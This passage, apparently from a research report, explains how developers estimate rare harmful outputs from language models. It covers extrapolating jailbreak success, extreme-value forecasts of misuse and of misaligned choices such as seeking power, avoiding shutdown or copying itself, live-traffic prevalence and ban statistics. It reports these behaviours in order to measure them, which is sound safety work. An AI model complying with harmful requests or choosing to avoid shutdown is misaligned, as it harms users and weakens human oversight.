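for rates below 50%. Suppose a blend with α = 0.7 complies 10% of the time and one with α = 0.8 complies 1% of the time. Each step of 0.1 divides the rate by ten, so the forecast for the original model, at α = 1, is one in 10,000.

The straight-line assumption comes from observation, not theory, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may fail in other settings. If each step beyond 0.8 instead divided the rate by 100, the true probability would be one in a million, and the forecast would be 100 times too high. The measurements may not reveal such a bend, because with at most 100 answers per blend, the lowest nonzero rate a tester can observe is 1%. A forecast of one in 10,000 therefore extends the line across two orders of magnitude without any data.

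The claim of up to 30 times fewer samples comes from a narrow test on one model, Qwen 3 4B. Pernice and Aranguri started with 200 harmful requests and kept those that the model refused 100 times in a row. They split these by whether the model answered at least once in 100,000 attempts. They then measured how often a method gives a higher estimate to a request the model answered than to one it never answered. This measure, called AUROC, is 100% for perfect sorting and 50% for guessing.

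AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so a method that made every probability 100 times too high would score as well as one that got them all right. The test therefore supports using extrapolation to find the prompts that most need further testing, but it doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are accurate. Extrapolation also beat importance sampling, but the samples in that comparison came directly from the altered model, without the tuning step that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights.

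### Single tokens and unreadable stories

Wu and Hilton studied a simpler version of the problem in their 2024 paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their models always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input, a string of tokens drawn independently of one another. They wanted to estimate how often a random input would lead to one particular next token. According to a summary by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), they tested three very small models on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs, usually too few for plain sampling to find the token even once.

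Importance sampling was more accurate than the alternative, which fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolates into its tail. But the alternative can produce an estimate even when no search finds an example of the failure. ARC acknowledges that the setting is unrealistic, because a filter could easily block a single bad token and worrying behavior usually takes many tokens.

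*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) looks at complete answers and describes a three-stage framework: define the rare event, estimate its probability, and examine examples of it. The paper estimates how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read by a standard readability formula. The method starts with one story, cuts it at a random point, and has the same model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favors unusual readability scores. After millions of these steps, run with the rule favoring unusual scores to different degrees, a statistical correction recovers the original probabilities.

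With about 400 million tokens for each approach, this method reached scores orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could measure. Doubling the number of steps still changed some of the rarest estimates by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues trust them only to the right order of magnitude. Many of the least readable stories were a single syllable repeated dozens of times rather than sophisticated prose, and the model gave this text a high probability.

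This approach works best with a score that rises gradually as an answer gets closer to the event. A verdict of harmful or harmless can't guide the search until it happens to find a harmful answer. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their word events, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

### Who can use these methods

Importance sampling requires the probability the target assigns to each sampled answer, and Angell and colleagues' version also requires the target's weights to build the sampling model. Extrapolation requires the next-token scores of both models as they generate an answer. Developers have all of this for their own models, and often versions with less safety training too, as Pernice and Aranguri note. Outside researchers can use these methods on open-weight models, or on closed models if the developer gives them access.

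Dorman and colleagues argue that outsiders could apply their basic method through an ordinary commercial interface, because the method requires only the text of the answers. The interface would have to let testers write the start of an answer for the model to continue, which some services don't allow.

None of these studies tested a large commercial model. Angell and colleagues limited their study to single questions and to models that don't reason at length before answering. They show how to extend the formula to reasoning and conversations, but the weights would then be products over thousands of tokens. For a conversation, the tester would also need a model of how the user replies.

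## Forecasting failures among 100,000 prompts from 1,000

A developer who knows the elicitation probability of every test prompt still has to estimate how the model will respond to prompts nobody has sent yet. Suppose 1,000 test prompts, sent once each, produce no harmful answer. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of answers could still be harmful, so 100,000 similar prompts might produce between zero and 300 failures. In February 2025, Erik Jones of Anthropic and colleagues published a method to narrow this range. It uses how close each prompt came to producing a failure, which varies between prompts even when the model refuses all of them. Unlike SABER, which forecasts the effect of more attempts at the same goals, this method forecasts the effect of more prompts.

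### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues define three measures for a set of n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Worst-query risk is the highest of these probabilities:

max(p₁, …, pₙ)

Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%. It is a trait frequency, and the trait is that the prompt triggers the behavior routinely. Aggregate risk is an event probability, the chance of at least one failure when users send each prompt once:

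1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The three can differ enormously for the same prompts. In each row of the table, 100,000 prompts have an aggregate risk of about 95%.

| Elicitation probabilities | Worst-query risk | Behavior frequency above 50% | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt at 0.003% | 0.003% | 0 | 95% |
| Ten prompts at 26%, the rest at zero | 26% | 0 | 95% |
| One prompt at 95%, the rest at zero | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 95% |

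In the first row, a tester who sent any one prompt 1,000 times would have a 97% chance of seeing no failure. But 100,000 prompts, each with a 0.003% chance of failure, would produce three failures on average. At least one failure is therefore very likely, even though a developer who reported only the behavior frequency would truthfully report zero.

The right measure depends on the decision. Aggregate risk matters most when a single failure would be a disaster. Worst-query risk matters when an attacker can find the most effective prompt and resend or share it. Developers can use behavior frequency to see how many prompts cause failures reliably enough to reproduce and fix.

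### Extrapolating from the highest scores

All three measures depend heavily on the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. The forecast therefore estimates a quantile, the elicitation probability exceeded by one prompt in n. For n = 100,000, this is roughly the highest probability to expect among 100,000 prompts. A test set of 1,000 prompts usually contains no prompt with a probability that high, so the developer has to extrapolate.

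The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p and spreads probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line, so an extrapolated score always converts back to a valid probability. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has a score of −2.22, and 50% has a score of 0.37.

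Next, let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ, known as the survival probability. The method assumes that among the highest scores, its logarithm follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by ordinary least squares from the ten highest scores in the test set. If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Substituting this into the line gives

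−log n = aQ(n) + b

and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints the last formula with −b in place of +b, which does not follow from the line above it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, the most detailed later test of the method, give the version with the plus sign. To get the forecast probability, the developer reverses the transformation:

p = e^(−e^(−Q(n)))

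Combining the two formulas shows that −log p is proportional to n^(1/a), which is a power law.

That makes a forecast easy to work out by hand. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. In base 10, −log p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

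| Prompts | −log₁₀ p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.22% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

This example has a slope of a = −5.68 and an intercept of b = −19.5. With these values, the correct formula gives 1.7% at 100,000 prompts, while the printed one gives 99.6%. The printed formula also gives 98.6% at 100 prompts, where the measured value was one in a million. The printed formula is almost certainly a misprint, since forecasts calculated with it could not have matched the test results.

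The same line gives the other two measures. To find the behavior frequency above 10%, the developer solves for the n at which the forecast reaches 10%. Here n is about 2.6 million, so about one prompt in 2.6 million exceeds that threshold. For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a set of prompts, drawing probabilities for ordinary prompts from the measurements and for extreme prompts from the fitted line. In the example, the aggregate risk over 100,000 prompts is about 12%, seven times the worst-query risk, because many prompts less risky than the worst one each add a little.

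### Why the scores might follow a line

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the highest values in large samples. For many distributions, this highest value follows one of three shapes. One, the Gumbel distribution, has an upper tail that shrinks exponentially, so the logarithm of its survival probability is very nearly a straight line at high values.

Jones and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type. Their main evidence is that the line fits their data. They also draw an analogy with training language models, where a similar logarithm of the error falls steadily as developers use more computing power. Searching through more prompts for the most dangerous one is, like training, a form of optimization, so they expect a similar pattern.

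Even if the scores belong to this type, the line may bend. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that normally distributed scores have a curved tail on this plot, although their maxima approach the Gumbel shape. A line fitted to a short stretch of that curve will overestimate the scores further out. If the distribution has a heavier tail, the line will underestimate them.

Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate from a less safe model to estimate failures on a single prompt. They suggest that the pattern may have more to do with how the prompts in a dataset differ than with the model's outputs in a given situation. The forecast depends on both, so the same model could have a different slope if a developer used a generator that wrote more varied prompts.

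### The test with 19 substances

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemical substances and nine biological ones. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that complies with harmful requests wrote 100,000 prompts about each, all from one general instruction. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests.

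For each substance, the team chose one short sentence containing harmful information about it and calculated the probability that the model would answer with exactly that sentence. This takes only one run of the model per prompt, while sampling answers would have taken far too much compute. For behavior frequency, the team used the probability of one informative keyword in the sentence, given the words before it. This probability is higher than that of the whole sentence, so more prompts cross the thresholds.

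The researchers then randomly split the prompts into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared each forecast with the actual result. They also tested a simpler baseline, the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The last two rows come from a separate test, on misaligned choices.

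| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The baseline does worst on behavior frequency because the share of prompts above a score threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so a moderate error in the score becomes a huge error in the share. The extreme-value method also makes better use of extra data. When the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts, the method's error for worst-query risk fell by 0.68, while the baseline's fell by only 0.08. Most of the additional prompts are ordinary and do little to improve the baseline's forecasts.

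The paper's best-known result is that 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That figure comes from one of the more favorable settings, in which the team used 900 prompts to predict the outcome for 90,000. Across the main test's settings for worst-query risk, some of which start from only 100 prompts, the share was 72%.

The 86% may also rest on few forecasts. A split into 900 and 90,000 prompts uses most of the 100,000 for a substance, so each pair of substance and model allows only one split. If the 86% covers all 19 substances and four models, it represents 65 of 76 forecasts, with a 95% Wilson interval from 76% to 92%. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the forecasts for one substance use the same prompts on different models.

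The misses in the main test were large. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 2,500. Jones and colleagues also report average absolute errors below 0.02, but most of the probabilities in this test were tiny, so even a very inaccurate forecast could have a small absolute error. A forecast of one in a billion for a true risk of one in a thousand is too low by a factor of a million, yet its absolute error is only about 0.001.

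### Why the forecasts are usually too high

The extreme-value method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. A forecast with no bias would be too low about half the time.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain part of the tendency to overestimate. To draw the line, the method needs an estimate of how rare each of the top ten scores is. Jones and colleagues don't state their rule for this, but their published chart matches a standard one that places the highest of 1,000 scores at one in 1,001. On a logarithmic average, only about one prompt in 1,780 exceeds the highest score. The rule places the tenth-highest score almost correctly, at one in 100 instead of one in 105. The method therefore treats the top score as more common than it usually is, which makes scores appear to rise too quickly as prompts get rarer.

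Other placement rules can remove this bias. Schwarzer and Niekum warn against keeping the bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores in the fit, the length of the forecast and the shape of the tail. A developer who wants a margin can add a chosen amount to an unbiased forecast.

### Sampled answers instead of one sentence

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor estimate of the probability of a harmful answer, since a model can convey the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with sampled answers. They drew 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 for substances where successes were very rare, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the keyword. They left out substances for which one of the first 100 prompts already succeeded at least half the time, because a developer would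 not need a forecast for them.

Forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The paper reports the average absolute error as 0.12 in the appendix but 0.172 in the main text. For comparison, assuming that the highest probability in the test set would also be the highest in deployment gave an absolute error of 0.29 and an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude.

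These errors are much smaller than those in the main test, partly because the task was easier. The deployment sets had at most 10,000 prompts, and an observed rate based on 100 answers must be either zero or at least 1%.

When the highest probability was below 50% in testing but above 50% in deployment, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. A developer can't tell how much to trust such a prediction without knowing how often the method predicts crossings that don't happen.

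Sampling noise can also create a false trend in the extrapolation. Suppose all 1,000 test prompts have an elicitation probability of 1%. With 100 answers each, about three prompts will show 5% or more by chance. These three will be among the ten points that determine the line, so the line will rise even though the true maximum stays at 1%. Comparing the forecast with deployment data may not reveal the problem, because measured rates in a larger set will include even more extreme flukes. The effect is less serious for prompts that succeed tens of per cent of the time, since 100 answers measure those rates fairly well.

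Angell and colleagues call Jones and colleagues' risk measures hand-crafted proxies and replace them with importance-sampling estimates of how often a judge would find an answer harmful. They report that these estimates, combined with extreme-value theory, accurately predict both average and worst-case harm on prompts outside the test set. The estimates are closer than the proxies to what a developer cares about, but the forecast then depends on the judge and on a sampling model that covers every common way the target fails.

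### Choosing between two answers

The other main test involved no attacker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) for settings such as sales, medicine and education. The researchers combined them with 107 two-choice questions, each with one answer that showed a tendency to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the model's probability of choosing that answer. The researchers then forecast the highest probability that any system prompt would produce.

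The average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline, which Anthropic's summary describes as 2.5 times lower. That average includes questions where at least one system prompt in the test set had already made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative. Only the remaining questions need a forecast, and on those the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions, the baseline had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.06 compared with 0.07.

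The method still has an advantage on the hardest questions, but it is smaller than the headline suggests. Jones and colleagues also caution that a model's choice on an invented two-option question may not match what it does in open-ended use.

Another experiment tested whether the forecasts could help a red-teamer choose between a cheap model that writes many prompts and an expensive one that writes fewer but better prompts. Choosing by forecast was right in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the more common winner would have been right in 54%. In the settings where the choice mattered most, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time, which is the only one of these accuracy figures that Anthropic's summary gives.

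### Ten points and no interval

Each forecast is a single number based on ten scores. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result can change considerably depending on which test set is used, and they list uncertainty estimates as future work.

In the worked example, a rough calculation gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 21% for the forecast of 1.7% at 100,000 prompts. The calculation assumes that the tail is exactly straight and that the value at 1,000 prompts is known. Even then, the spacing of the top ten scores determines the slope only to within a factor of about two in either direction. A least-squares fit uses the scores less efficiently, so its interval would be wider. Using more than ten scores would reduce the noise in the slope estimate, but the additional scores would come from less extreme prompts, where the line may have a different slope.

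Statisticians have methods for calculating such intervals. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025), for example, starts with a confidence interval for a quantile beyond the range of the data and uses it to build prediction intervals for extreme events. The guarantee for these prediction intervals holds only if the confidence interval is reliable, which again depends on how well the assumed shape describes the tail.

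The tests also extrapolate over a much shorter range than real deployment would require. The longest jump for worst-query risk, from 100 prompts to 90,000, is just under three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries is six. Jones and colleagues say that forecasting at real scale requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but small errors in the slope add up over that distance. In the worked example, the forecast for a billion prompts is 45%, but it would be 9% if −log p shrank by a fifth instead of a third with each tenfold increase beyond 1,000 prompts.

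### When the test set misses a kind of prompt

A straight line also can't predict a kind of failure that the test set doesn't contain. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an approach that succeeds half the time, and the other prompts follow the worked example. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones. The developer would then forecast a worst-query risk of 1.7% for 100,000 prompts. But about ten of those prompts would succeed half the time, which would make the aggregate risk over 99% instead of 12%.

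This can happen even if the test and deployment prompts come from the same source, as Jones and colleagues assume. They tested that assumption under the most favorable conditions, because one model wrote all the prompts for a substance from one instruction. Real users' prompts vary much more, and an attacker who learns from refusals will look for approaches that the test set lacks.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on eleven open-weight models, using 85,601 real English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, every model's forecast was too low for at least one deployment size. At the worst size for each model, the true value was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast.

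The test overstates how badly the method would do in normal use. Jones and colleagues never used fewer than 100 test prompts, and picking the worst deployment size for each model selects the largest errors. Beginning a reply with an offensive word is also very different from explaining how to make a weapon. Still, the test contradicts the idea that the method's errors are usually on the safe side. The abstract of an earlier version, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, described overestimation as the typical case.

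The direction of the error can depend on the size of the test set. In a related analysis of about 121,000 flagged prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast a tenfold increase from test sets of different sizes. On average, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low, those from 5,000 were slightly too high, and those from 25,000 were clearly too high.

They also measured how forecasts change when the test prompts are milder than those the model will face. In an artificial game where a small model has to keep a password secret, the typical error was about 1.8 orders of magnitude when the test and deployment sets had the same mix of prompts. When the test set contained only the mildest type and the deployment set only the others, the typical error rose to about 3.7 orders of magnitude, and 67 of 70 forecasts were too low.

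### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the simple forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast failures in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. In the password game, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely.

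The first attempt on WildChat prompts improved the forecasts but left the models mostly producing asterisks instead of usable replies. The training had limited changes to the model at the wrong point in its output, so the usual check for damage missed the problem. A gentler version of the training reduced the forecasts' squared error by a factor of about three, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

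Training against a forecast can improve the score without making the model safer. The score covered only the first token, so a model that learned to leak the password later in its reply would have looked safe. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore searched 8,064 longer replies from a trained model of one size and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training. They recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training.

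To deal with unfamiliar prompts, Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to forecast after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, update the line as new prompts arrive, and estimate how much longer the system can run before the risk becomes too high. The test prompts would then come from actual users, but a sudden change in their behavior could still make the forecast wrong.

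## Rare conversations in live traffic: from weekly shares to people and events

Developers can also measure rare behavior in users' real conversations with a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Although this figure concerns users in distress rather than misuse, it is a useful example because OpenAI gives the denominator, which published counts of misuse usually lack.

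| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (wider definition) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The rows overlap because some users show more than one kind of sign, so the share of users who show at least one kind is between 0.15% and 0.37%.

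OpenAI calls the estimates an initial analysis that may change materially, and warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect such low rates. Its detection system can't find a useful share of the real cases without also producing false positives, which may outnumber the real cases. The post doesn't give the system's error rates, the number of conversations analyzed or a confidence interval, so a reader can't tell how far the true share might be from 0.15%.

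The estimate describes a single week but has since been applied to later ones. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new shares. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied the old share by 900 million and got 1.35 million people a week. That figure is correct only if the share stayed the same while the user base grew.

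### From a week to a year

A reader might want to know how many people this affects over a year. The weekly share can't answer that. If the same people show these signs every week, 0.15% of users do so over the year. If every user instead has an independent 0.15% chance each week, the yearly share is

1 − (1 − 0.0015)^52 = 7.5%

With a fixed group of 900 million users, the first case treats the weekly share as the frequency of a trait and gives 1.35 million people. The second treats it as the probability of an event and gives about 68 million. The table adds a case between them, in which 2% of users each have a 7.5% chance per week and the rest have none.

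| Who is at risk | Weekly share | Yearly share | Flagged again the next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 0.15% every week | 0.15% | 0.15% | 100% |
| 2% of users, at 7.5% a week | 0.15% | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| Everyone, at 0.15% a week | 0.15% | 7.5% | 0.15% |

The last column shows what data would help. OpenAI could report how many of the accounts it flags in one week are flagged again the next week, but one week of follow-up isn't enough. If each crisis lasts four weeks and nobody has more than one in a year, 75% of flagged users will reappear the next week, but the yearly share will still be about 2%. OpenAI would have to check again after several months, or count the different accounts it flags in a year and divide by the number active in that year. That denominator would be larger than 900 million, because some people use ChatGPT in only a few weeks of the year.

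False positives would distort the yearly count much more than the weekly one. Suppose half of each week's flags are wrong and fall on random users, while the real cases are always the same people. Over a year, the system would flag about 3.9% of users, and only about one in 50 of those users would be a real case.

### Users, conversations and messages

Converting the share of users into a share of conversations or messages also requires knowing how much people write. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot in a week and send 200,000 messages in 50,000 conversations. Fifteen users, or 0.15%, show signs of distress. If each shows them in a single message, the signs appear in 0.03% of conversations and 0.0075% of messages. If each shows them in four conversations, with ten such messages per conversation, they appear in 0.12% of conversations and 0.3% of messages.

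When both shares use the same definition, dividing the message share by the user share shows how many flagged messages the average affected user sends, relative to the average user's total messages. For psychosis or mania, 0.01% divided by 0.07% is one-seventh, so if the average user sends 50 messages a week, the average affected user sends about seven flagged messages. Rounding alone makes this ratio very uncertain, since the published figures would fit anything from one-fifteenth to almost one-quarter. For suicidal planning, the ratio is meaningless because the message share uses a wider definition than the user share.

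### Harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the conversation as their unit of analysis. They analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, looking for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They used Clio, an Anthropic tool that has AI models analyze conversations so that staff don't have to read them.

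A small model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. Severe reality distortion potential, which includes confirming a user's delusional beliefs, appeared in about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% (95% Wilson interval 0.072% to 0.081%).

The interval is narrow because the sample is large, but it doesn't account for either model's errors. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating. If it kept the same share of conversations with severe reality distortion, correcting for this alone would raise the figure to about 0.085%, which is outside the interval. The larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. But this measure counts a severe rating for a moderate conversation as agreement, so it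 is weak evidence of how accurate the severe category is.

"Potential" means that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found signs that this had actually happened in 0.048% of conversations. They looked for these signs in conversations rated moderate as well as severe, so dividing 0.048% by the 0.076% rated severe doesn't give the share of severe cases that led to distortion. They think 0.048% is probably a lower bound, since users may never realize that a belief is false, or may not come back to say so.

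Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The number of people would be lower if some users had several of these conversations. The calculation assumes that people use this chatbot as they use Claude, where software development makes up about 40% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. If ten percentage points of traffic moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 percentage points even if the model behaved the same way.

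The screening step also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because the study was about whether Claude disempowers people with legitimate aims. Its rates therefore can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

### What 11.4 million bans count

The largest published numbers on misuse are counts of banned accounts. Anthropic has released them every six months, first in *Platform Security* (2025), then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January 2026 and July 2026 editions.

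| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic doesn't report the number of active accounts alongside the bans, so the share of accounts it banned could have risen much less. Even a known share would not be a misuse rate. The number of justified bans is roughly

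people who break the rules × accounts per person × share of those accounts detected

If each of these three factors doubled, bans would rise eightfold while the number of rule-breakers only doubled. People who open a new account after each ban raise the second factor, and better detection raises the third. OpenAI has seen offenders return. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes renewed activity by a probable Russian influence operation.

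A ban also doesn't always mean someone tried to do harm. Anthropic's 2025 editions mention only violations of its Usage Policy, while the 2026 editions add its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. According to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026), the company may also ban users under 18. The total would count a banned 16-year-old who used Claude for homework the same as an adult scammer.

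Some bans are mistakes. Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, about 3% of the number of appeals, and 42,000 in the first half of 2026, about 11%. The increase could mean that detection had become less precise or that reviewers had become more lenient. Neither percentage can be used as a false-positive rate for all bans, because most banned users never appeal, and those who do are probably more likely to be innocent.

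Even the unit of a count can change from one period to the next. Anthropic reported 5,005 "pieces of content" to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in the second half of 2025, and submitted 15,079 "reports" in the first half of 2026. The number tripled, but one report may cover several pieces of content, so the content reported could have more than tripled.

### Threat reports are collections of cases

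Developers also publish threat reports, which describe misuse in detail. Anthropic's latest, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Counting the cases in such a report would mainly show what the investigators found worth describing.

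OpenAI instead counts networks, which can contain any number of accounts. It disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of banned accounts that probably originated in China, but does not give the number of accounts they contained.

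The number of cases also depends on where investigators look. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public sources among the ways the company finds cases. More tips or more investigators would produce more cases even if misuse stayed the same.

Ratios without the underlying rates are also hard to interpret. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. This ratio would stay the same if both uses grew tenfold, though it may be reassuring about the balance between them.

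Anthropic has also tried to measure how its cases change over time. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored the risk of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They conclude that more attackers are using AI and that their actions carry higher risk.

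The first of these can't be established from the data, because Guru and colleagues selected accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the attacker's techniques. The selection could also explain the second. If the likelihood of higher-risk accounts entering the dataset, relative to low-risk ones, rose about 2.5 times, their share would rise from 33% to 56% even if the attackers hadn't changed. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but they also see more attackers asking for help inside networks those attackers have already broken into. That is evidence of a real change, though it comes from the same selected accounts.

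### Estimating a rate from a stratified sample

To estimate a misuse rate, a developer has to sample its traffic. The simplest method is a random audit, in which people label conversations drawn at random. This needs no classifier, but it requires many labels when misuse is rare. At a true rate of 0.1%, reducing the relative standard error to 10% takes about 100,000 labeled conversations.

A classifier can read everything, but its count mixes real cases with false alarms and leaves out the cases it misses. Stratified sampling combines the two methods. The developer uses the classifier's scores to divide the traffic into groups, called strata, and labels a random sample from each. It samples a larger share of the high-score strata, where harmful conversations are more common, and then weights each result by the size of its stratum:

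estimated rate = Σ (Nₕ/N) × (xₕ/nₕ)

where Nₕ is the number of conversations in stratum h, N is the total, and xₕ is the number of harmful ones among the nₕ that people labeled. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations in a week and can afford 6,000 labels.

| Classifier score | Conversations | Labeled | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 4,000 |
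| Medium | 490,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 4,900 |
| Low | 9,500,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 6,000 | 420 | 8,900 |

The estimated rate is 8,900 in 10 million, or 0.089%. Without the weights, 420 harmful conversations in 6,000 would give 7%, which is almost 80 times too high. The classifier alone would have flagged the 10,000 high-score conversations, giving a rate of 0.1%. This is close to the weighted estimate only because about 6,000 false flags happen to roughly offset the about 4,900 harmful conversations the classifier missed in the medium stratum.

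Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-score stratum. Sampling error in the other two is about 2,200 conversations either way. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 sampled low-score conversations is harmful, the harmful share of that stratum could still be as high as 0.1%, or 9,500 conversations. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.07% to 0.2%. A random audit with 6,000 labels would find about five harmful conversations, which gives an interval of 0.04% to 0.2%. In this example, stratification raises the lower limit but hardly changes the upper one. Lowering the upper limit would require labeling many more low-score conversations. If the developer labeled 30,000 and found none harmful, the upper limit for that stratum would fall to 950 conversations.

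Each label in the low-score stratum represents more than 3,000 conversations, so one false alarm there would raise the estimate from 8,900 to about 12,100. Reviewers do disagree. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A second reviewer should therefore check every harmful label in this stratum.

The result is a share of conversations. To estimate the share of users, the developer should sample users and examine all of their conversations in the period, because a random sample of conversations gives heavy users more weight.

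### Why red-team rates can't be multiplied by traffic

Multiplying a red-team success rate by the total number of messages greatly overstates the number of successful attacks, because nearly all messages have nothing to do with an attack. Suppose 2% of red-team attempts succeed and the service handles a billion messages a day. Applying the 2% to every message gives 20 million successful attacks a day. If only one message in 100,000 is a real attempt, there are 10,000 attempts a day and, at the same success rate, 200 successes.

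Even 200 assumes that real attackers are as skilled as the red team and want the same things. If type j of attacker makes aⱼ attempts and succeeds at a rate of sⱼ, the expected number of successes is

Σ aⱼsⱼ

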